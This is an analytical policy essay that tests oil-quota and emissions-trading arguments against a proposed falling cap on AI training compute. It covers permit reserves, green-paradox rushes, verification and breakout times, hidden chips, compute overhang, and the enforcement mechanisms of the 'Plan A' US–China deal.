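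Between 2008 and 2012, companies could save allowances. A recession cut their emissions, and they also used cheap credits from projects abroad. They entered 2013 with 1.75 billion spare allowances, more than the system's average yearly emissions since then of about 1.5 billion tonnes. The credits account for about 1.1 billion of the surplus. The total supply of allowances was too large. Giving them away didn't create the surplus by itself, since selling the same number would have left just as many unused.

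When the EU agreed on a remedy in 2015, the price was well below €10 a tonne, according to Budín (2026), in *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn*. The Market Stability Reserve, as the EU calls it, has operated since 2019. Each year the European Commission counts the unused allowances and adjusts future auctions by a fixed rule:

- If there are more than 1,096 million, it withholds 24 per cent of the surplus.
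- Between 833 million and 1,096 million, it withholds whatever exceeds 833 million.
- Below 400 million, it releases 100 million from the reserve.

The surplus at the end of 2024 was 1,148 million allowances, so the Commission withheld 24 per cent of it, or 275.5 million. A year later the surplus had fallen to 1,023.5 million, and the rule required the Commission to withhold 190.5 million. Allowances in the reserve above 400 million become invalid, as 270.5 million did on 1 January 2025.

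The price passed €100 for the first time in February 2023. The reserve probably helped, but the EU had also adopted stricter climate targets, and high gas prices had made power companies burn more coal.

The Commission now wants to relax the system. In April 2026 it proposed to stop cancelling allowances and keep them as a buffer, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits*. In July it proposed a higher cap, up to 260 million additional allowances to pay for removing carbon from the air, and further changes to the reserve, as Sandbag's *EU ETS review* (2026) reports. A later government can release buffered allowances onto the market, which it can't do with cancelled ones. If a compute cap had such a buffer, companies could lobby for its release whenever permits became expensive.

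A reserve for compute permits would also have to work much faster. If the regulator cut a surplus by 24 per cent a year while training methods became three times as efficient each year, the remaining surplus permits would represent 0.76 × 3 ≈ 2.3 times as much effective compute after one year. The regulator would have to remove two-thirds of the surplus each year to keep its effective compute from growing.

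## Testing the claim that a cap makes development predictable

With a falling cap, everyone would know in advance how large the biggest legal training runs will be in, say, 2030. Companies, governments and researchers could then prepare, instead of guessing how fast their rivals will grow. Economists and geologists worked out a similar argument for oil, where shrinking national quotas were supposed to replace price shocks and shortages with an orderly decline. Much of that argument depends on oil being finite.

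### How owners decide when to sell oil

In 1931 the American economist Harold Hotelling asked how fast the owner of a mine or oilfield should sell its contents. Suppose a barrel sells for $60 and costs $20 to extract. The other $40 is scarcity rent, the part of the price above production cost that exists only because supply is limited. At 5 per cent interest, an owner who sells today can turn that $40 into $42 by next year. Waiting is more profitable only if next year's rent will be higher than $42.

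If owners expect more than $42, they leave oil in the ground, which reduces today's supply and raises today's price. If they expect less, they sell now and the price falls. They stop shifting their sales only when they expect rent to grow at the rate of interest, r:

rent after t years = (rent today) × (1 + r)ᵗ

In the example, if extraction still costs $20 after ten years, the rent will have reached $65 and the price $85. Buyers use less as the price rises, so in theory output falls gradually and predictably without any quota.

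Actual prices haven't followed the rule. *The Optimal Extraction of Exhaustible Resources* (2014), a policy paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared the rule with long price records for 11 resources. In the twentieth century, safe US government securities paid 1.14 per cent a year above inflation, but none of the 11 prices rose that fast. Tin came closest, at 0.71 per cent. Coal rose by only 0.13 per cent a year from 1650.

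Falling extraction costs are an unlikely explanation for this. They would let rent grow while the price stays flat, but they would eventually have to fall below zero. With a constant price of $100, an initial extraction cost of $90 and rent growing at an interest rate of 4 per cent, rent would rise from $10 to $100 in 59 years, at which point extraction would have to cost nothing. *On the empirical significance of the Hotelling rule* (2009) suggests a more likely explanation. Owners extract the cheapest deposits first and the rest cost more to extract, so rent grows more slowly than the interest rate and may eventually fall.

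### The Oil Depletion Protocol

Colin Campbell, a petroleum geologist, expected world oil production to peak soon and did not trust markets to manage the decline. He first outlined an international agreement in 1996, according to Resilience's *About the Oil Depletion Protocol* (2006). The American journalist Richard Heinberg promoted it in a 2006 book.

Campbell's *Oil Depletion Protocol* defines the depletion rate as a year's production divided by the amount left, including an estimate of undiscovered oil. Under the agreement, no country may produce above its present depletion rate or import above the world's rate. For example, a country that produces 30 units a year and has 1,000 left has a depletion rate of 3 per cent, so each year it may extract at most 3 per cent of what remains.

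| Year | Left at the start | Permitted output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 2 | 970 | 29.1 |
| 3 | 940.9 | 28.2 |
| 11 | 737.4 | 22.1 |
| 24 | 496.3 | 14.9 |

Output falls by 3 per cent each year, and the total over all future years is

30 + 30 × 0.97 + 30 × 0.97² + … = 30 / (1 − 0.97) = 1,000

This is exactly the amount in the ground. If the country produced 30 units every year instead, it would run out after 33 years. Under the Protocol it never quite runs out, and two measurements determine the rate of decline, so negotiators don't have to argue about it.

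Heinberg's *How to avoid oil wars, terrorism, and economic collapse* (Resilience, 2005) applies the formula to real countries. In 2004 the world produced 24 billion barrels of conventional oil and had an estimated 906 billion left, a depletion rate of about 2.6 per cent. Norway produced 1.07 billion and had about 13.5 billion left, a rate of 7.9 per cent, although the article gives 7.4.

New discoveries would raise the limit. If the country in the example found another 100 units during the first year, it would start the second with 1,070 and could produce 32.1. This rewards countries for exploring, but also for overstating their reserves. A country that had 1,000 units and claimed 1,500 would get a depletion rate of 2 per cent. Its output would fall more slowly, and after about 54 years it would exhaust its reserves while still producing ten units a year. Campbell's text therefore requires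 countries to let outsiders audit their reserves.

### Promised benefits and objections

Supporters expected the Protocol to steady prices. Its targets would be gradual and known in advance, and the FAQ page on Heinberg's website, also titled *Oil Depletion Protocol*, says they would provide "a framework of predictability". The 2006 booklet points out that unpredictable prices discourage investors from paying for new transport and more efficient factories. Countries would also have time to adapt. The FAQ cites a report for the US Department of Energy that estimated that preparation would take a decade or more of intense effort.

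Another hope was that guaranteed shares would reduce hoarding. A buyer who fears a shortage fills every storage tank, which makes the shortage worse, but a buyer with a guaranteed share has less reason to do so. In an interview with Casal Lodeiro (2026), *What an overlooked oil protocol reveals about managing resource decline*, Heinberg said that leaders tend to hoard when growth meets limits, and recommended sharing supplies through rationing instead.

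No country has tested these predictions. Portugal's parliament passed the Protocol, but it had no practical effect, and Oakland, California, endorsed it in principle. Heinberg blames the lack of action on governments' preference for short-term gain.

MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, disputes the geological premise, arguing that technology creates resources by making new deposits usable, so nobody can know how much is left. Events have supported this criticism, with American crude oil output more than doubling in the decade after 2008 as companies learned to extract oil from shale. The Protocol covered only conventional oil, so its formula left out much of the supply that later mattered most. Environmental critics object instead that a decline of about 3 per cent a year is too slow to prevent dangerous climate change, and Heinberg agrees.

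The claim that a cap would steady prices also has a theoretical weakness. When demand rises in an ordinary market, producers can sell more, which limits the price increase. Under a fixed quota they can't, so the price rises until some buyers drop out. A quota therefore makes the quantity predictable but the price more sensitive to changes in demand.

### Why the formula doesn't work for compute

A regulator can't calculate a depletion rate for compute, because training doesn't use up a reserve, so there is no remaining amount to divide by. As of January 2026, the world's AI chips could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP a year would be about 0.5 per cent of that, but this percentage is only a share of one year's capacity.

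The sum in the oil formula also loses its meaning when applied to compute. If a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP falls by two-thirds each year, the permitted total over all future years is 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but that total doesn't correspond to any real-world quantity. The regulator has to choose the rate of decline from estimates of how fast training methods improve and a judgement about acceptable risk. Both are much easier to dispute than an audit of an oilfield.

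Hotelling's reasoning fails for a related reason. It applies to goods like oil, where the owner of a barrel can choose to sell it this year or next. An unused chip-hour can't be saved, so there is no reason to expect its price to rise at the rate of interest. The price depends on how many chips exist and how much people want to use them.

Permits that companies can save would be an exception, because their holders would face the same choice as an oil owner. If a permit cost $35 million today and interest were 5 per cent, holders would sell unless they expected a price of at least $36.75 million next year. But if methods became three times as efficient by then, the price of each unit of *effective* compute would fall to 1.05/3, or 35 per cent, of today's. A company that wasn't worried about competitors would therefore wait, which adds to the danger of letting companies save permits.

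The Protocol's supporters also argued that its sacrifices were small, because oil production would decline anyway and importers would only be cutting back early. They thought even a country that adopted it alone would benefit, since it would be better prepared when shortages came. This argument does not apply to compute, because the world's AI computing power would keep growing without a cap. A country that limits its own training gives up models it could have had, and no later shortage will force its competitors to do the same.

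A government can end the scarcity created by a compute cap whenever it changes its mind. An oil company may misjudge how much oil is left in a field, but a change in policy won't add more. Investors under a cap would therefore face more political risk. Suppose a chip maker spends $100 million on a production line for chips that can only run approved models, and the line earns $40 million a year for five years if the cap lasts. At 10 per cent interest, those earnings are worth $152 million today, more than the line costs. But if the government has a 20 per cent chance of repealing the cap each year, the cap has only a one-in-three chance of lasting all five years. The expected earnings are then worth only $85 million today, so the company shouldn't build the line.

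A 20 per cent chance of repeal is plausible. The American reporting threshold for large training runs lasted about 15 months, and the government abandoned its three-tier system of chip allocations before companies had to comply with most of it. In oil and gas, uncertainty about climate policy also seems to have reduced investment, in addition to the effect of the policies themselves (Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti, *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment*, 2023).

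### What a timetable still offers

This part of the oil argument doesn't depend on a finite reserve, because people can plan around a credible timetable whether its limits come from geology or from law. The sums at stake in AI are very large. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $720–740 billion. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Bank of America expects the largest data-centre companies to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

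Much of this money buys things that take years to build or to pay for themselves:

- *Chips.* Large technology companies generally spread the cost of a server over five or six years in their accounts, although some investors think AI chips become outdated in two or three. A chip installed in January 2027 could still be in use at the end of 2031.
- *Data centres.* A large site usually takes one to three years to build, and its electricity connection can take longer.
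- *Chip factories.* TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. A factory that took as long and started in January 2027 would open in mid-2031.

A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP that began in January 2027 and fell threefold each year would be about 7 × 10²³ by mid-2031, less than a hundredth of its starting level. A factory owner would therefore want to know the later cap before building. A government that announced each year's limit only a few months ahead would give the owner almost no useful information.

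A cap on training would still put only part of this investment at risk, because owners can use the same chips to serve customers. Suppose a company buys 100,000 H100s for $3.1 billion, at roughly their 2025 price, and writes off the cost evenly over five years. After two years, $1.9 billion remains. If a cap then forces the company to stop using the chips for frontier training, and serving customers earns three-quarters as much, it loses about $470 million of that value. With enough notice, it could have bought fewer chips or spent less on the fast connections that large training runs need. The loss would be greater if many companies switched their chips to serving customers at the same time and drove down the price of that service.

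Investors are already unsure whether this spending will pay off. In late October 2026, Alphabet lost almost $500 billion in market value in one day after reporting slower advertising growth, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). The companies are also borrowing more than ever. A sudden cap would add to the uncertainty, but one with a long timetable could reduce it, because companies would know how large their rivals' training runs could be.

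AI developers need less notice than factory owners, since they can plan a training run a year or so ahead. They would mainly need to know whether a run that starts under one limit is allowed to finish under the next. Safety researchers would also benefit. If each year training compute grows fivefold and methods improve threefold, the largest models will have 15³ = 3,375 times as much effective compute after three years, and tests that work today may be useless by then. If a falling cap keeps effective compute level, researchers can spend that time studying models much like the ones they already have.

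The regulator would still have to correct the timetable as methods improve, but it could limit these corrections in advance. For example, a treaty could require the cap to fall by a factor of at least two and at most four each year. A company would then know that a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP will be between 1.6 × 10²⁴ and 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three years. That is still an eightfold range, but it's much better than having no range. However, the regulator couldn't respond fully if methods improved tenfold in one year.

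### The green paradox

Advance notice lets people prepare for a limit, but it also lets them act before it applies. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn calls this the green paradox when it affects fossil fuels. In the example of the $60 barrel, suppose the government announces a tax of $10 a barrel from next year, which the owner would have to absorb. Next year's rent falls from $42 to $32, while selling today still brings in $40 plus interest. Owners sell more now, today's price falls, and people burn more oil. In an earlier article, also called *The Green Paradox*, Sinn (2009) compared a policy that gets stricter over time to an announced expropriation.

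The argument depends on the fuel already existing. *The Green Paradox* (Sinn, 2015) contrasts fossil fuels with cars. A carmaker that expects lower demand makes fewer cars, but an oil owner has a stock that will lose value if it stays in the ground.

Researchers have found some evidence for the mechanism. Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, studied the Waxman–Markey bill, an American climate bill of 2009–2010 that never became law. They compared daily changes in a prediction market's odds of the bill passing with changes in the price of oil for future delivery, and found that the price fell when the odds rose. They estimate that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption at the time by 2–4 per cent.

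Lower prices don't always lead to more pollution, though. In November 1990 the United States adopted a cap on sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations, which took effect in 1995. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012), in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, found strong evidence that coal prices fell before the cap took effect. But across the whole sample, coal use did not rise by a statistically detectable amount, and only power stations with enough flexibility in how they bought coal burned more. Power stations didn't switch to dirtier coal either, and some chose cleaner coal. Most coal was sold under contracts that lasted about ten years, and some states required companies to submit their compliance plans for approval, so many had little room or reason to burn more coal before the cap began.

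Bogmans and colleagues found that climate policies reduced investment by listed oil and gas companies by 6.5 per cent between 2015 and 2019. The companies expected lower demand and cut back early, which is the opposite of what the green paradox suggests. Both reactions could occur together, because a company may sell the oil from its existing wells sooner and also drill fewer new ones.

### Training before the limit applies

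Chip makers are more like Sinn's carmakers than like oil owners, because they have no equivalent of oil reserves that will lose value if left unsold. If they expect a cap to reduce demand, they have reason to build fewer factories, just as the oil and gas companies cut their investment.

AI developers may still rush before a cap takes effect, because a future limit on an activity can make it more attractive now, even when no resource is running out. Smulders, Tsur and Zemel (2010) showed this in *Announcing Climate Policy*, using an economic model in which announcing a carbon tax early raises emissions before the tax begins, however plentiful fossil fuels are. According to Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, people respond to the coming policy by investing early in machinery, which uses energy. The result holds even if people doubt that the government will carry out its plan. *Uncertain Climate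 Policy and the Green Paradox*, also by Smulders, Tsur and Zemel, finds a similar rush when nobody knows the starting date. A vague promise of a future compute cap could therefore cause a rush too.

A developer would train early because it can keep using the model after the cap takes effect. Suppose a company plans a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for six months after a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP takes effect. It could train just before the deadline instead, but it would have to use methods that are half a year older. If methods improve threefold a year, they improve by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, in six months, so the early run would be equivalent to a later one of about 1.15 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is only 15 per cent more than the cap allows, which is hardly enough to justify changing the company's plans.

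A larger planned run changes the result. If the company had intended to use 10²⁷ FLOP, training six months early would be equivalent to 5.8 × 10²⁶ with the later methods, almost six times the cap. In general, a planned run of C FLOP is worth bringing forward by t years to avoid a cap of K if

C / gᵗ > K

where g is the yearly improvement in methods. This leaves out the cost of getting chips earlier and the advantage of having the model sooner. A cap far below what developers planned to use therefore creates a strong reason to rush, while one only slightly below it does not. Gradual tightening helps too. If the cap falls exactly as fast as methods improve, the best legal model is equally good every year, and a company gains only time by going first. But if the cap fell tenfold a year while methods improved threefold, last year's largest run would be worth more than three of this year's, and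 developers would have a new reason to hurry before every deadline.

A rush to train also does a different kind of harm from a rush to sell oil. Oil sold this year can't be sold next year, so faster extraction mainly changes when people burn it. But developers could train a large model before the cap and still do every run the cap permits afterwards, so the rush adds to the total amount of training.

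The supply of chips limits any rush to buy them at short notice. Even Microsoft, one of the largest buyers, cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, according to Fitzgerald. In 2023, Chinese companies reportedly ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips because they feared tighter American export rules, but the US government restricted those chips that October, before most were due to arrive. Early buying makes more sense before a limit on chip purchases, or a count that will decide national quotas, than before a limit on training.

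Developers could rush by moving chips they already have from other uses to training and research. A company that uses 66 per cent of its compute for these purposes could raise that to 80 per cent, which would give it 21 per cent more compute for them within weeks. It would lose some customers, but only temporarily.

Governments can reduce the rush by closing the gap between the announcement and the first limit. Di Maria, Smulders and van der Werf (2008), in *Absolute Abundance and Relative Scarcity*, found that emissions rise immediately when a carbon cap is announced before it takes effect. For compute, a government could freeze the maximum size of training runs on the day it announces the timetable and schedule the reductions for later years. Investors would still have several years' notice of the reductions, and nobody could set a new record for run size in the meantime. This would be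 difficult to do by treaty, since months of public negotiation would warn developers well before any freeze.

### Predicting rules, prices and capabilities

A cap can make the *rule* predictable. If a treaty sets a timetable and limits how far regulators may change it, everyone can work out roughly how much compute will be legal in a given year, provided they believe the treaty will last. Investors would probably take a cap more seriously if opposing parties supported it or if loosening it required several countries to agree.

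A cap would do less to make *prices* predictable. In an earlier example, the government issued 40 permits, which sold for $35 million each. If a new method makes every permit worth $15 million more to developers, the government still issues 40, and the price rises to $50 million. A government could promise to sell extra permits whenever the price reached $50 million, but the cap would then no longer be firm. The price of ordinary chip-hours might also move unexpectedly, because a stricter training cap would free chips for serving customers, and nobody knows how quickly customer demand will grow. A per-run cap involves no permit prices but would have the same effect on chip prices.

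Most people want to predict capabilities, and a cap helps with that only partly. Suppose that, without a cap, physical compute will grow threefold to fivefold a year and methods will improve threefold to sixfold a year. After three years, effective compute could be anywhere from 729 to 27,000 times its present level, about a 37-fold range. With a fixed cap, only the improvement in methods would be uncertain, and the range would be 27 to 216 times, or eightfold. That would be a real improvement, because the most extreme outcomes would become much less likely.

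Even an exact figure for effective compute wouldn't be enough to predict what a model can do. Scaling laws predict a model's average error, and a small reduction in error may or may not come with a dangerous new ability. Developers under a cap would also put more effort into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and training compute barely reflects the effects of either. A government that knew the exact legal limit for 2030 could still be surprised by what a model trained within it can do, so it would also need to test models regularly.

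The oil arguments hold up for compute only where they don't depend on a finite stock:

| Argument from oil | Premise it needs | Does compute meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity rent rises at the rate of interest | Owners can sell now or keep the resource for later | No for chip-hours; yes for permits that companies can save |
| The depletion rate determines how fast output should fall | A finite amount remains | No; regulators have to choose the rate |
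| Using less now leaves more for later | The unused resource keeps | No; an unused chip-hour is lost |
| A quota only starts an unavoidable decline early | Supply will fall anyway | No; computing power is growing |
| One country gains by acting alone | Shortages will force everyone to adapt | No; competitors can keep training |
| Gradual quotas steady prices | Demand changes little, or the quota adjusts to it | Doubtful; permit prices would absorb changes in demand |
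| Guaranteed shares reduce hoarding | Buyers hoard because they fear shortages | Only partly; a cap could itself encourage companies to stockpile chips or permits |
| A known timetable helps people invest | They expect the rule to outlast their investment | Yes, if the cap is credible |
| Announcing a limit speeds up sales | Owners have a stock that will lose value | No, but developers may train early because models last |

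## Testing whether countries would keep to the cap

A timetable helps people plan only if they expect governments to keep to it. No court can make the United States or China obey a cap on training compute, so each will comply only while it expects to do better by complying than by cheating. Its choice depends mainly on how much it could gain by cheating and how soon the other would notice.

### When restraint pays

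Suppose two countries agree on a cap and decide again in each period, such as a year, whether to keep to it. Five numbers describe their choice:

- T is what a country gets in each period in which it cheats while the other complies.
- R is what each gets in a period when both comply.
- P is what each gets in a period when both race.
- k is the number of periods before the other country detects the cheating.
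- δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a government gives to the next period compared with the present one. An impatient government has a low δ, and so does one that expects the agreement to collapse soon anyway.

A country that cheats does better for a while than one that complies, and both do better under the cap than in a race, so the payoffs rank T (cheating) > R (complying) > P (racing). Once a country detects cheating, it abandons the cap and both countries race from then on.

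A country that always complies receives R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ). A cheat receives T for k periods and P in every later one, for a total of (T(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏP)/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good as cheating if

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4 = 0.5. If cheating is detected after one period, δ must be at least 0.5. If it is detected after three, δ³ must be at least 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.79. If the payoff from cheating, T, is 20 instead of 5, the right-hand side rises to 17/19, or about 0.89.

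| Gain from cheating | Lowest δ if detection takes one period | Lowest δ if detection takes three periods |
|---|---|---|
| T = 5 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| T = 20 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The second row represents a country that cheats in the hope of a decisive advantage, meaning AI so far ahead that other countries can't resist it. Even with quick detection, compliance then requires more patience than it does with slow detection in the first row. If the advantage is decisive, the problem is worse than the formula suggests, because the other country can no longer punish the cheat. The cheat keeps collecting 20 forever, so no value of δ makes compliance worthwhile.

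Fear of AI reduces the incentive to cheat, but moderate fear does little to sustain an agreement. Suppose a country that cheats has a probability p of losing control of its own system, an outcome it values at −20. The expected gain from cheating is then 20(1 − p) − 20p = 20 − 40p, which falls below R once p exceeds 42.5 per cent. A government that believed the risk was that high would keep to the cap even without inspectors. But a government that put the risk at 10 per cent would still expect 16 from cheating and would need a δ of 0.87 to comply, even if cheating were detected after one period.

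### How fast a country could break out

Arms controllers use the term breakout time for how long a country would need to produce a prohibited weapon after it stopped complying. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb. For a training cap, breakout time is the compute of the prohibited run divided by the useful speed of the cluster. At 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s, which gives these times:

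| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |

Suppose inspectors visit each site every 30 days, and governments need another 10 days to study the findings and respond. A site that starts a prohibited training run just after a visit has 40 days before governments respond. To prevent a run of 10²⁵ FLOP from finishing in that time, no site could have more than about 7,200 H100-equivalents. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit would be about 720,000. Enforcing a low cap at larger sites therefore requires continuous monitoring.

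A low cap gives other governments more time to respond once someone breaks it, though. If models become dangerous at 10²⁷ FLOP and the cap is 10²⁵, a training run on 100,000 H100s would pass the cap within three days but need another 287 to reach the dangerous level. Other governments could use that time to detect the run and stop it. If the cap were 10²⁷, they would have no such margin. Better training methods shorten the margin. If they cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 290 days to train now would take 32 days in two years.

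Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, worries that under monthly audits a company could wait for the auditor to leave and then violate the cap until the next visit. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, he proposes that research data centres continuously publish their activity logs so that rival companies and foreign governments can look for violations. Companies would lose most of their technical secrets.

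AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that a US–China slowdown doesn't have to wait for new technology, because both countries could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. That might work for data centres that auditors know about, allowing for some error in the companies' accounts, but it wouldn't reveal a secret government project. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that Plan A's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring for verification between states as not started or not on track.

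### How many chips governments could find

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments can monitor known data centres and track new chips. If those measures failed, inspectors could cut a site's power, and governments could halt chip production, since only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need.

Finding undeclared chips is harder. Epoch AI's data covers 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips as fast as an H100 could train a 10²⁷ FLOP model in 29 days if one owner had them all in one place.

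An inspector can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch has located data centres that hold about 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large ones. The limit of about 10,000 H100s for satellite detection comes from a test in which a computer program recognised every larger data centre and missed every smaller one. These results assume that nobody is trying to hide data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

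If governments track all new chips successfully, they have to search for hidden ones only once, at the start. The hidden stock can't grow after that, and the chips in it gradually break down and fall behind newer designs.

Kokotajlo believes that about 99 per cent of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres that owners could declare. One per cent of the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026 is 150,000, enough for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in two days or 10²⁷ FLOP in just over six months. On these figures, a hidden project could exceed any cap proposed so far.

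Kokotajlo thinks the more important question is whether a hidden project could overtake the legal ones. If 1 per cent of the world's compute were enough to reach superintelligence in two years, he argues, the companies that have most of the rest could do it in months, and an agreement would be even more urgent. If progress needs much more compute than that, the hidden project will be too slow to matter for several years. This is a good argument for a cap that lets legal developers keep improving their models, but a weaker one for a strict freeze, under which the legal projects stop improving while the hidden one catches up.

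Role-playing exercises give a little evidence about whether governments would cheat. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 of them, in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. Three or four ended with an international agreement to shut down AI and rebuild it slowly, while the United States, China or both ran a secret project on smuggled chips. The players faced no real consequences, so the exercises mainly show that informed people find this kind of cheating tempting.

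Smuggling could also prevent an agreement that both sides want. If the Chinese government doesn't know where all the smuggled chips in China are, it can't prove that it has declared them all. American officials would suspect it of hiding the missing ones.

### Why a collapse could be faster than the original race

An oil exporter that abandons its quota can sell the oil it saved only as fast as its wells and pipelines allow, but a country that abandons a training cap can use its compute overhang at once, including the chips built while the cap was in force. If the world's AI computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will be 36 times as large after three years. A training run that would have taken 290 days using all the world's AI computing power at the start would then take eight days.

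Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* applies this to AI systems that improve AI. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040. Plan A estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (5² = 25 times as fast) and about 14 hours by 2040 (5⁴ = 625 times as fast).

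The overhang includes banned methods as well as chips. Researchers would know of these methods, and a country that left could apply them all immediately. More countries and companies would also have enough compute to try.

Whether the overhang makes a cap a bad idea depends on how dangerous the race would be without one. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent with an immediate race, 15 per cent with a cap that holds, and 70 per cent with a cap that collapses. The cap is then safer if its chance of collapse is below (50 − 15)/(70 − 15), or about 64 per cent. If the three risks are instead 10, 5 and 40 per cent, the chance of collapse must be below (10 − 5)/(40 − 5), or about 14 per cent. People who expect little danger from the race should therefore demand much stronger evidence that a cap would last.

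### Limiting, destroying or restricting the chips

A limit on chip production would stop the overhang from growing. A country that left the agreement would have to build factories and data centres before it could expand, which would give the others years of warning. Forethought leans towards banning new data centres and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through better methods. Governments could still build more chips later if the ban proved too restrictive, but they would find it very hard to get rid of chips that had already been built.

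Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but sees several drawbacks. Nobody can take back a method once others know it, and methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. New methods may also change how models work, which could make existing safety techniques fail. Running more copies of a familiar design is less likely to cause that problem. A safer design might also need ten times as much compute. For example, models that reason in readable text may be less efficient than models that reason in internal numbers that people can't follow. Companies with plenty of chips could still use the safer design.

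Destroying chips at the start would remove the existing overhang. The world's 15 million H100-equivalents would have cost about $465 billion at $31,000 each, roughly the 2025 price of an H100. Governments would also have to shut the chip factories, or a country could replace what it had lost. Destruction also makes hidden chips more valuable. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would equal less than 1 per cent of the declared total today, but nearly 7 per cent of what remained if governments destroyed nine-tenths of the declared chips. This was less of a risk when navies scrapped battleships under the Washington Naval Treaty, because battleships are hard to hide for long.

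Restricting chips to serving existing models would preserve most of their commercial value, but how much it reduced the overhang would depend on the method. Chips restricted by a legal rule or a software lock could train again as soon as someone removed the restriction. Chips that physically can't train a frontier model would reduce the overhang more, but they could still run thousands of copies of a model that does AI research, or produce data for training models on other chips.

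A government could apply the legal version to its own companies almost immediately, through the 100 per cent customer minimum. Lifland and colleagues doubt that the United States and China could check compliance on each other's territory without preparation. In an emergency, each might have to switch off most of its chips until engineers had fitted equipment that limited the chips to running finished models.

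Limiting chip production and redesigning chips work well together, because the limit keeps the stock of chips small and the redesign makes them less useful for cheating. But these measures would also hold back ordinary AI services, which a cap on training is supposed to leave unaffected.

### What Plan A would do

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, accepts a large overhang but aims to make it easy to destroy. Its 2029 deal comes shortly before AI could have fully automated AI research and delays superintelligence until 2040.

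Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists the rules on chips:

- Chip factories, buyers and data centres register with the government and accept inspections.
- Buyers need permission to resell chips.
- Data centres have to be very secure against cyberattacks.
- Data centres that train models publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they are running the code they claim to run.
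- Chips eventually contain software that lets either the United States or China stop them.

Phones and laptops are exempt, because training one frontier model on them would take an estimated 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and laptops in the world. Astral Codex Ten compares the rules to those for addictive medicines, which burden manufacturers and pharmacies without turning the country into a surveillance state. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the proposed monitoring equipment would let governments read most of what people and businesses ask AI systems to do. A government could keep the monitoring and drop the promised privacy protections.

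Plan A's most unusual proposal is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China in a country such as Canada, where the rival could destroy them with less risk of starting a war. American chips would also need regular coded messages from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. If the deal broke down, each country could destroy the other's new data centres, leaving both with roughly the compute they had before the deal.

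The authors don't expect the plan to come about by default. According to Friedman, they individually give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance, and estimate a 48 per cent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk is constant, it is about 6 per cent a year, so δ can't be higher than about 0.94. In the earlier example with T = 20, that value is high enough if detection takes one year but not if it takes three.

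The concessions that persuade a country to join a deal can also weaken its incentive to comply later. Plan A lets China catch up in methods and narrows its gap in compute. If this raised China's payoff from an open race from 1 to 2.5, while T stayed at 5 and R at 3, the δ required for China to comply, with detection after one period, would rise from 0.5 to 2/2.5 = 0.8.

### Whether anyone would destroy the data centres

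Under nuclear deterrence, a country refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation. Forethought points out that the same logic could protect a country that cheats under Plan A. If the United States cheated, China would know that it would lose its own data centres if it destroyed the American ones. China might also end up further behind in compute. In the scenario for 2040, the United States has about 1.75 times as much compute as China, but each country also stores some older chips that the other can't destroy, and the American store is ten times as large.

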